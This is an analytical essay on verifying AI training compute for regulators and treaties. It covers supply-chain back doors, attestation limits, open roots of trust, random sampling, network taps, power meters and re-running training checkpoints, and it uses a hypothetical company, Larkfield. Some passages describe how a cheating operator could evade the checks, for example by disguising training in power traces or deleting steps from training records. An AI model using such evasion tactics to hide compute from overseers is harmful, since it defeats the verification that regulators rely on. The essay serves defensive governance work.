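When the attacker is a government, Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat than laboratory attacks on finished chips. Even a rich state could hardly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, but a single change to the design or at the factory can affect every chip in a production run.

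### The makers of one accelerator

Nvidia planned to start shipping systems built around its Rubin GPU in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a GPU with 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, called dies, and 288 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the main suppliers for its whole product range, some of which may not be involved in making a particular Rubin. The countries below are where each company has its headquarters or main operations.

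| Stage | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Joining dies and memory in one package | TSMC's CoWoS process | Taiwan |
| Assembly and testing | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Fabrinet | Taiwan, Thailand |
| Building servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo, ASUS, Quanta and others | United States, China, Taiwan |

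NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for the complete Vera Rubin systems, with 150 partners in Taiwan. Many of these partners probably make racks, cables or cooling parts and do not handle the security circuits. The verifier depends most on the companies that handle the design files, the dies, the fused secrets and the circuit boards.

NVIDIA overstates the protection when it says in the same announcement that hardware attestation will "ensure the system is tamper-proof". Attestation can expose unapproved firmware but not an altered circuit that still reports the approved hashes.

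### What outsiders can test

Nvidia has published the source code of its main GPU driver and its attestation tools, but most of the firmware inside the GPU is closed. Gu and colleagues therefore had to infer its structure from Nvidia's patents, which use deliberately broad language, and from experiments. They added tracking code to the open drivers and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software indirectly.

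The team could observe messages to and from the H100 GPU's three small security processors but not the code inside them, so the work shows how the GPU normally behaves but can't rule out a hidden function.

More testing would not rule out a back door. A hidden command could work only when someone supplies a secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such numbers, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need around 10^22 years to try them all. Ordinary tests are good at finding accidental faults, but a competent saboteur would design a back door to pass them.

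A laboratory could open the chip and photograph its circuits, but this usually destroys the chip, and the laboratory would need Nvidia's secret layout for comparison. Nvidia could give a regulator the layout and access to its suppliers. Gloria Z objects that this only transfers trust from the vendor to the auditor. This matters less to a regulator that employs the auditor than to a rival government that must take the auditor's word.

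### Open roots of trust

Engineers can make the design easier to check by publishing the part that hashes and signs. The most advanced project of this kind is OpenTitan, a small security chip that Google and its partners spent seven years developing. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the chip, but anyone may inspect the design or manufacture it. Google expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year.

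Outsiders have also attacked the finished chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, exposed the die with acid and precision milling, disturbed it with lasers and tried to infer its keys from physical side effects of its calculations. The work led to several improvements. Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, took part, so the evaluation was not wholly independent, but other laboratories can repeat it because the test tools are public. Nobody outside Nvidia could do such a study on an H100 with as much knowledge of its design as the evaluators had of OpenTitan's.

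OpenTitan is a separate chip and can't show what happens inside a GPU. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, is an open root of trust that chip designers can build into a processor or GPU. According to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD has committed to using it in its server chips. Although Nvidia co-founded Caliptra, the H100's firmware remains closed.

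*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about one fifty-thousandth of the transistors in a Rubin GPU. Caliptra is therefore small enough for specialist firms to check important properties mathematically, which would be hopeless for the entire GPU. But Caliptra still depends on the rest of the GPU. If a closed part of the GPU can run code that Caliptra never receives, the signed hashes will be correct but incomplete.

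A published design can also contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a public American standard for generating random numbers. They propose having designers from rival countries justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a choice's real purpose.

Caliptra's current management falls short of that. Anyone can contribute, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four are American. A Chinese engineer could read the design and propose a change, but three of these companies could reject it.

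### Keys that no factory wrote

Even a chip with a flawless open design needs a secret key, and a factory that writes the key into the chip may keep a copy. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) avoids this by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control. For example, when the power comes on, some memory cells tend to start as 0 and others as 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip corrects for the few cells that change from one start to the next and computes the same key each time, so it doesn't have to store the key in fuses.

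Gloria Z treats physical unclonable functions (PUFs) as the one way to avoid trusting the vendor for a key's origin, but this is true only of the secret itself. Somebody still has to certify that the public key belongs to a real chip, and a dishonest factory could replace the PUF with a circuit that returns a number the factory already knows. Some commercial chips use PUFs, but Ansari reports that using them to identify AI chips in a registry still needs research on security and feasibility.

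### Registries and custody records

A chip registry lists every chip's identity, owner and location, and a custody record shows who held the chip at each stage. Together they let a verifier look for missing chips the way an accountant looks for missing money. Suppose a factory tests 10,000 dies and scraps 1,500. Packaging ruins another 100, which leaves 8,400 GPUs. If the server makers received only 8,300, the verifier knows 100 GPUs are missing.

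Someone also needs to witness the destruction of the 1,500 dies recorded as scrapped, because the factory's records alone don't prove it happened. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and ship good ones in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Their registry would also cover chip factories and some of the machines inside them, since an unregistered factory could make unregistered chips.

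Ansari rates registries as achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. The entries would still be self-reported until an inspector compared them with real chips. Identifying each GPU by its device key would be sensible, because the dummy servers in the New York case showed how easily people can move a serial-number sticker.

### Testing random samples to destruction

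A registry can show that a chip went missing but not that someone altered its circuits. For that, Aarne and Petrie would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, test their behaviour and their response to tampering, and photograph some of them in detail. If n chips contain a back door and the verifier samples a fraction p of production, then

chance of sampling at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

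If the verifier samples one chip in a thousand, its chance of picking at least one altered chip is less than 10% when 100 chips have been altered, 63% when 1,000 have, and 95% when 3,000 have. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognised only half, the chance of detecting at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to 39%.

Sampling works best against a change to a whole production run, since every sampled chip would contain it. Delivering chips at random helps against a change to a small batch. If a factory altered 100 of a million chips and Larkfield received 8,000 at random, it could expect to get fewer than one altered chip on average. To reliably get more, Larkfield would have to corrupt the allocation as well as the factory.

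Destroying 0.1% of production would cost little compared with the chips' value. Obtaining a trustworthy layout to compare the photographs with is harder, so the method suits small, open security chips better than GPUs. An auditing framework that Ansari cites includes destructive testing at its highest level of assurance, but its developers do not consider that level feasible yet.

### Joint inspection and joint manufacture

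Rival governments could also watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc in every factory that makes the guarantee processor, the proposed companion chip that monitors an AI chip. An inspector would have to authorise any design change on the production machines, and laboratories independent of the manufacturer would test the results. Ansari finds that these inspections need some more research but no fundamentally new technology.

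Taiwan and the United States would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to the factory that makes Nvidia's best GPUs. A separate security processor would be easier to share, because it is much simpler and could probably come from an older factory with fewer secrets to protect.

If the blocs couldn't agree on one processor, each could make its own. Both processors would follow the same specification and process the same data, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would work only if the other bloc had built in the same one. Aarne and Petrie expect that a second set of security parts might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. The two sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Each bloc could also disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the design protects against forgery better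 than against sabotage. Nobody has built a jointly made device of this kind.

### Washington, Beijing and each other's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", and it demanded an explanation with supporting documents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

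Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. When it introduced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, Nvidia added that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

The regulator based its claim on unnamed experts, which is weak evidence. Nvidia's denial is more plausible, because the company would lose customers worldwide if a back door were proven. But the denial is still a company's statement about closed firmware, so Beijing has the same reason to want proof as a regulator reading Larkfield's utilisation figure. American politicians have given Beijing further grounds for suspicion by proposing location checks and, in Representative Foster's case, chips that must verify a licence. These are public plans for future chips and don't show that the H20 has a hidden function.

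Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 have another reason for doubt. In February 2026 the American government licensed small sales to specific Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. A Chinese security officer might see this inspection, which an American official would see as a safeguard against diversion, as an opportunity to tamper with the chips. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing from these licences and didn't know whether China would allow the chips in.

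The same doubts would arise in reverse if China reported its computing on Huawei chips. Huawei would certify the keys, and the Chinese government, which could give Huawei orders, would make the report, so Washington would have no good reason to accept the signatures. An American agency can rely on Nvidia's signature more easily because it can demand Nvidia's records and prosecute its managers, but it has no such power over Huawei.

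If a data centre in China used Nvidia's chips, the US government would be fairly confident in the signatures, but the Chinese government would fear spying or a remote shutdown. Huawei's chips would remove China's worry, but the US would then fear forgery. Using both brands would not help, since each government would still distrust half of the machines. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty probably can't rely only on vendors from one country.

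### Control over the people who use the chips

Some critics object to trusted hardware even when nobody suspects a back door, because a chip that proves to outsiders what it is running can also let a vendor or government decide what it may run. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, has no comparable power to switch off a member's reactors. Ansari warns that authoritarian governments could abuse such control over chips, that large AI companies could use it against smaller competitors and open research, and that countries that import chips would come to depend on the few that make them.

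Defenders reply that designers can separate reporting from control. A root of trust can hash firmware and sign the result without being able to stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie distinguish hardware that only verifies from hardware that enforces rules. They also distinguish fixed rules that apply to everyone from the power to shut down a particular user. If the hardware only verifies, a user who refused verification could keep computing, though other governments might respond with sanctions.

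Open designs let users check that no shutdown function exists, and they can shift control from the manufacturer to the owner. Google says OpenTitan supports "ownership transfer", which lets the owner decide when to update the firmware without the manufacturer co-signing. This needn't weaken verification, because the chip can still report a fingerprint of whatever firmware the owner chooses. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* quotes Georg Sigl, of the research institute that tested OpenTitan, as calling open hardware vital for technological sovereignty.

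The reply is sound only if the limits last. A vendor that can install signed firmware without the owner's consent could add a shutdown function years after the sale. The owner therefore needs the right to refuse updates, and the verifier needs the right to stop accepting reports from firmware with known flaws. An open design reassures the owner only if the factory built the hardware to match it, so the owner has as much interest as the verifier in checking random samples.

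### What each setting has to assume

A company that checks its own machines against its own safety policy has little reason to suspect the chip maker, so it can accept the chip maker's design and certificates and focus on keeping the firmware up to date. However, its attestations will not convince anyone who suspects the company itself.

A domestic regulator has to suspect the reporter, but it can usually assume that Nvidia wouldn't risk its business to help Larkfield cheat. This assumption fails when the reporter designed the chip, so the regulator should then ask for a root of trust that outsiders have examined.

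In export control, an American agency can trust the American vendor's design and keys while distrusting everyone who handles the chips after the sale. Aarne and Petrie note that hardware for enforcing one country's export rules does not have to satisfy other countries, although being open about what it does would still be valuable. Buyers who fear the hardware can choose another supplier.

| Setting | Whom the verifier can trust | What it still needs |
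|---|---|---|
| Company self-regulation | Vendor, factories, carriers and the company's own staff | Up-to-date firmware and routine attestation |
| Domestic regulation | Vendor and factories, if independent of the reporter | Device keys recorded at installation; visits to check for tampering |
| Export control | Vendor and factories, but not distributors or buyers | Registry, custody records and location checks |
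| Treaty between rivals | No single vendor or government | Open design agreed by both sides, joint inspection of production, random destructive tests and a shared registry |

The treaty setting still requires some trust. Both sides must assume that their own inspectors are loyal, that the random choice of samples is fair and that a laboratory can recognise an altered circuit. A third country must also assume that the two blocs aren't colluding.

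Negotiators may not have long to arrange joint oversight, because it is practical only while a few factories make all the advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could break down by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically), and that the most important hardware mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to be ready. If governments had started in 2026, the hardware would have been ready between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest.

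## Checks that do not rely on the reported chip

Rival governments should not try to develop a chip that they both trust, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Developing one could take most of a decade. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A saboteur can change how a chip behaves by altering the chemical treatment of its transistors, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope.

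Cankaya would have each side bring its own computer instead. The computers receive the same data and run the same check, and no result leaves the room unless the computers agree. A back door in one computer is then of little use, because the others would give a different answer. The only parts that both sides must inspect contain no logic, such as a splitter that copies an optical signal and is just two glass fibres fused together.

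### From network traffic to a verdict

Suppose Larkfield's government has signed an AI treaty with a rival, which acts as the verifier. Cankaya assumes that a government and its companies may cheat together, so the design treats them as one reporter. It works as follows:

1. The verifier installs a *network tap* on the cable that connects a group of Larkfield's servers to the outside world. The tap receives a copy of everything that crosses the cable and hashes it in batches, without interpreting it.
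2. Only the hashes leave the building. Larkfield gets a copy of the tap's output and recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. Larkfield stores the traffic, with a list of what each part was, such as an answer to a customer's prompt or a file download.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. Larkfield puts the matching data into a sealed room in its own building. It can't invent more convenient data at this stage, because the new data wouldn't match the hashes.
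5. The room holds at least three computers. Larkfield trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation that Larkfield says it did.
6. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict, which is normally just the list of hashes they checked.

If Larkfield can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A recomputation that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three computers get different results, they release nothing, and the two sides have to investigate.

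Even an honest recomputation can fail to match the original results, because AI chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Larkfield must therefore record the chip model, software versions, weights, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the results of one small language model exactly from such records, but with an emulator that isn't yet built for speed.

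Recomputing a large model takes a fast AI chip, which the verifier may not trust. A small, simple processor that the verifier does trust can pass the inputs to the fast chip and withhold Larkfield's claimed answer. Even a corrupt chip can't match an answer it hasn't received without doing the calculation.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. These proofs show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the data. One published system needs 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is slow, but the verifier only needs proofs for a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs serving a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

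### Secrecy, cost and missing parts

Larkfield's prompts, weights and code never leave its building, even in encrypted form. The sealed room is the weak point for secrecy, because it holds the verifier's computers alongside Larkfield's most valuable data. A computer rigged to leak data could do so one bit at a time by giving wrong answers, so Larkfield and the verifier would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

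The design also depends on traffic not bypassing the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, jamming and unannounced inspections to limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second. At five kilobits per second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five years to send out, but a hidden model's written answers could still get through at around 100 words a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a similar tap, acknowledges that the tap doesn't directly prevent hidden work but stops its results from leaving. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* extends this idea by measuring how much of the outgoing traffic a permitted computation cannot explain.

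Nobody has a firm price for the whole system. Cankaya's target is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Based on three weeks' research, MIRI estimates that parts for the defences against leaks would cost under 1% of the cost of the cluster. That figure excludes guards and installation.

Some components are already on sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has built a fixed-circuit filter for hidden messages, which a treaty would probably require, or tested the cross-checking computers against a determined attacker. Engineers also don't know how much of a data centre's traffic they could account for by rerunning its computations. Cankaya wants a system that could be installed in weeks or months, which is plausible for the network taps but optimistic for the other components.

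### Re-running part of a training run

The tap is most informative when customers are using a finished model, because their prompts and the model's answers cross the outside cable. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so the verifier would have to put its taps around the entire cluster or on the much faster links inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap storing everything on the internal links would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

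To check a training total, the verifier can instead re-run part of the training. Larkfield saves copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during the run. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next steps and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The total is the number of steps multiplied by the operations per step, so the verifier doesn't need the utilisation figure.

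Suppose Larkfield used 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP but deleted a fifth of the steps from its records to report 8.2 × 10^24. If it deleted one continuous block, the records would contain only one place where two steps falsely appear consecutive, and re-running 300 steps out of 100,000 would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment in ways that need little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. Larkfield could make the jumps smaller by deleting many short blocks, but random re-running would then be more likely to find one.

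Re-running 300 of the 100,000 steps repeats 0.3% of the work, which would take 64 H100s about 11 days at 40% utilisation. This assumes that Larkfield saved a checkpoint just before each chosen step. If Larkfield saved one only every 100 steps, re-running 300 whole intervals would repeat 30% of the training.

Larkfield might also design data or code that makes a false record reproduce correctly. Random starting weights and a random order for the training data would make this harder, but researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it trains. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computers needed for re-running "a tall order". Cankaya's design would address that objection by using three separately trusted computers, but it is still only a proposal.

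### Power draw and the amount of work

Larkfield's software can't edit the readings of a meter that the verifier has clamped to the power cable. The meter records only total energy, however, and the verifier has to infer the work from it:

energy = declared operations × their energy cost + hidden operations × their energy cost + overhead

Power draw is an imprecise check on compute because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that an A100 uses between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference comes from the number format, but the data matters too, since multiplying zeros takes less energy. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Larkfield could therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the verifier assume that the work needed more energy,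 and use the difference for hidden work.

The study calculates the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format. Each row of the table assumes the verifier knows everything in the rows above, plus something more.

| What the verifier knows, besides the energy total | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
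| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured AI model | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. It also overstates how much useful work a cheater could hide, since it assumes that the hidden operations only multiply zeros. If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as training a large model probably would, the limit would be 66%. Still, in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity while declaring 21.6%, and the energy total matched that of an honest run.

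The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no usable method for determining it exists yet. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100%. Even 5.9% would be too much for a strict treaty. If that percentage applied to Larkfield's H100s, it would equal about 470 chips at peak speed, which could pass the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in 25 days. All these figures come from individual A100s and their built-in energy counters, and nobody has published a version for a whole data centre.

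A power meter alone therefore can't show whether Larkfield's utilisation was 40% or 49% if the company is willing to cheat. It can still expose a crude lie, such as a claim that the chips were off all month.

### Power, traffic and the kind of work

Power draw is better evidence of what kind of work the chips did. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded an H200's power ten million times a second while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference (the use of a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, some of which partly succeeded, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

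Fitting such a fast probe to every chip would be hard, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated a slow power meter for a whole site. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective against the method. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small trials, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These results begin to fill the gap Ansari noted in tests on disguised work, although the power data is simulated. The method detects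 a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is closer to the regulator's problem because it uses recordings from a real H200, including some of training hidden inside declared inference.

Network traffic can also contradict a company's claim that it only answers prompts, since that needs little outside bandwidth, whereas training across many machines needs a lot. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry prompts and answers but not the data exchanged in large-scale training. Baker and colleagues describe the full analysis of tapped traffic as an unsolved problem, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for it.

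### Timed memory challenges

Larkfield may claim that some of its GPUs were idle. To test this, the verifier fills their memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for the data at randomly chosen positions under a tight deadline. A GPU that holds a hidden model has no room for all the random data, so it must fetch some of it from elsewhere and will miss the deadline.

Cankaya estimates that a read from local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and a fetch from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Random delays in a well-tuned connection are only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so a local read should be easy to distinguish from a remote fetch. But nobody has yet shown this over a data-centre network, and no error rate is available. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours.

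The challenge also shows only what was in memory when the challenge ran. Monfared and colleagues propose a lighter version that runs at random times while the GPU continues its normal work, but the reported chip itself does the calculation.

### Inspecting chips at random

An inspector can look for things that no remote check would show, such as a probe soldered to a memory line. Suppose Larkfield has altered 1% of its 8,000 GPUs, which is 80 chips, and the inspector examines 300. Each choice has a 99% chance of missing, so

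chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the fleet, so checking 300 chips would give nearly the same result for a fleet of 800,000. If Larkfield had altered only 0.1% of the chips, the chance of finding an altered one would fall to about 26%. An inspector who finds none can conclude that they would probably have found one if 1% or more had been altered, but not that there is a 95% chance that all the chips are sound.

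The calculation assumes that the inspector picks individual chips at random. Checking every GPU in 38 servers, 304 in total, would be more convenient, but if all 80 altered chips were in ten servers, the chance of opening at least one of those ten would be only about 32%. The inspector should therefore draw individual chips from across the site, even though this means opening up to 300 servers.

Larkfield must also have no warning, because if it knew which chips the inspector would examine, or had a day to prepare, it could swap in clean ones. Finally, the inspector must be able to recognise the alterations. If the inspector recognised only half the altered chips examined, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 78%. For changes inside the silicon, it could be close to zero without a laboratory.

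### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed.

| Layer | Intrusion and secrecy | Cost and lead time | Against a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Gives the clearest view of the work; can keep data encrypted | Already in recent chips, but a flaw may mean replacing them | Weak at present |
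| Network taps | Foreign devices handle secret data inside the site | Fits existing servers; taps on individual chips need new hardware | Promising but untested |
| Power meters and other sensors | Reveals less; the re-running that goes with it handles secret data | Simple devices, perhaps one per chip, plus trusted computers | Hard to forge but imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff might reveal too much | Cheap and soon available | Depends on the loyalty of accomplices |
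| Interviews with staff | Foreign officials question employees | Cheap and soon available | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Needs no consent | Uses existing agencies | Uncertain, and other countries can't check the findings |

Attestation, in the first row, is the least disruptive option for a company that already owns suitable chips, but it is the hardest to repair. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with flawed security features would cost $120 billion. A faulty tap or meter costs far less to replace, and its buyer can choose a simple design and a trusted supplier without slowing the AI chip. For a treaty between rivals, it makes sense to start with people and meters, add taps as engineers prove them, and treat attestation as supporting evidence until better chips are available.

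### Whether the layers fail together

Combining layers helps because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three layers each miss 20% of violations, and their failures are independent, all three miss 0.8%. But suppose half of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a corrupt guard who admits the same technicians to every machine. The three layers together then miss about 10%, compared with 4% for two independent layers.

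Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", which is fair for some pairs. Extracting a chip's signing key doesn't change its power draw, and a spy's report doesn't depend on either. But taps and meters both need trusted computers to re-run the declared work, so one flaw in the re-running software could defeat both layers. Both also need guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

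A small, carefully chosen team could also defeat all three layers that rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a secret project may need far fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Some layers interfere with each other. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between chips, so a tap on those links can't read it. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the decryption keys to computers that Larkfield supervises, or switching the encryption off in normal operation. Switching it off would also remove part of the evidence that attestation is supposed to supply.

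Verification layers can strengthen one another. Forging attestations across 1,000 servers requires technicians, who might reveal the forgery. Re-running the declared work narrows the power meter's range of error. A verifier should choose layers that reinforce each other rather than simply count them.

The technical checks at declared sites cannot find an undeclared data centre, because it has no tap or meter and inspectors do not know where to go. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the tracking of chips from the factory onward. Satellite images may provide leads, but they could miss a site that is underground, underwater or spread over many small buildings.

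### A judgement on Larkfield's report

Suppose a European regulator has to decide on Larkfield's report. An inspector recorded the device keys of all 8,000 GPUs when Larkfield installed them. All 8,000 have since answered unannounced requests with valid signatures, and their replies reached a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds. Larkfield has supplied its own logs for everything else, and nobody has looked for other chips.

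| Entry | Decision | Further evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity: H100 | Accept | None for now |
| Firmware: 7c1e | Accept with conditions | Proof that the version meets the regulator's minimum; attestations after every restart |
| Number of chips: 8,000 | Accept as a minimum | Sales records, cloud bills and electricity contracts that could reveal more |
| Length of training: 30 days | Accept with conditions | Site power records that show when heavy work began and ended |
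| Average utilisation: 40% | Reject as proof | Counter readings from every GPU, to compare with the logs |
| Training compute: 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Reject for now | The model's design, the number of steps, and checkpoints to re-run |
| Site: Johor, Malaysia | Accept that the chips are near Singapore and not in China | A visit, if the exact building matters |

Rejecting an entry doesn't mean accusing Larkfield of lying. The company's logs are the only evidence that utilisation stayed below 49%, the level at which the model would reach the European threshold, and the site's power use can't show whether it did.

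The regulator should ask for the checkpoints first, because they could make the utilisation figure unnecessary. If the sampled steps reproduce, the starting weights were random and the record contains no sudden jumps, the regulator can reasonably accept 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. These checks would not cover other models that Larkfield may have trained on spare capacity or undeclared chips. If Larkfield can't or won't supply the checkpoints, the regulator should not treat the model as below the threshold.

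A rival government should accept less from the same file. It would want to examine a random sample of the chips before accepting their identity, firmware or location, since Larkfield's government could have extracted the keys. It would also need the re-running to happen on its own computer, and some independent evidence that Larkfield has no other data centre.
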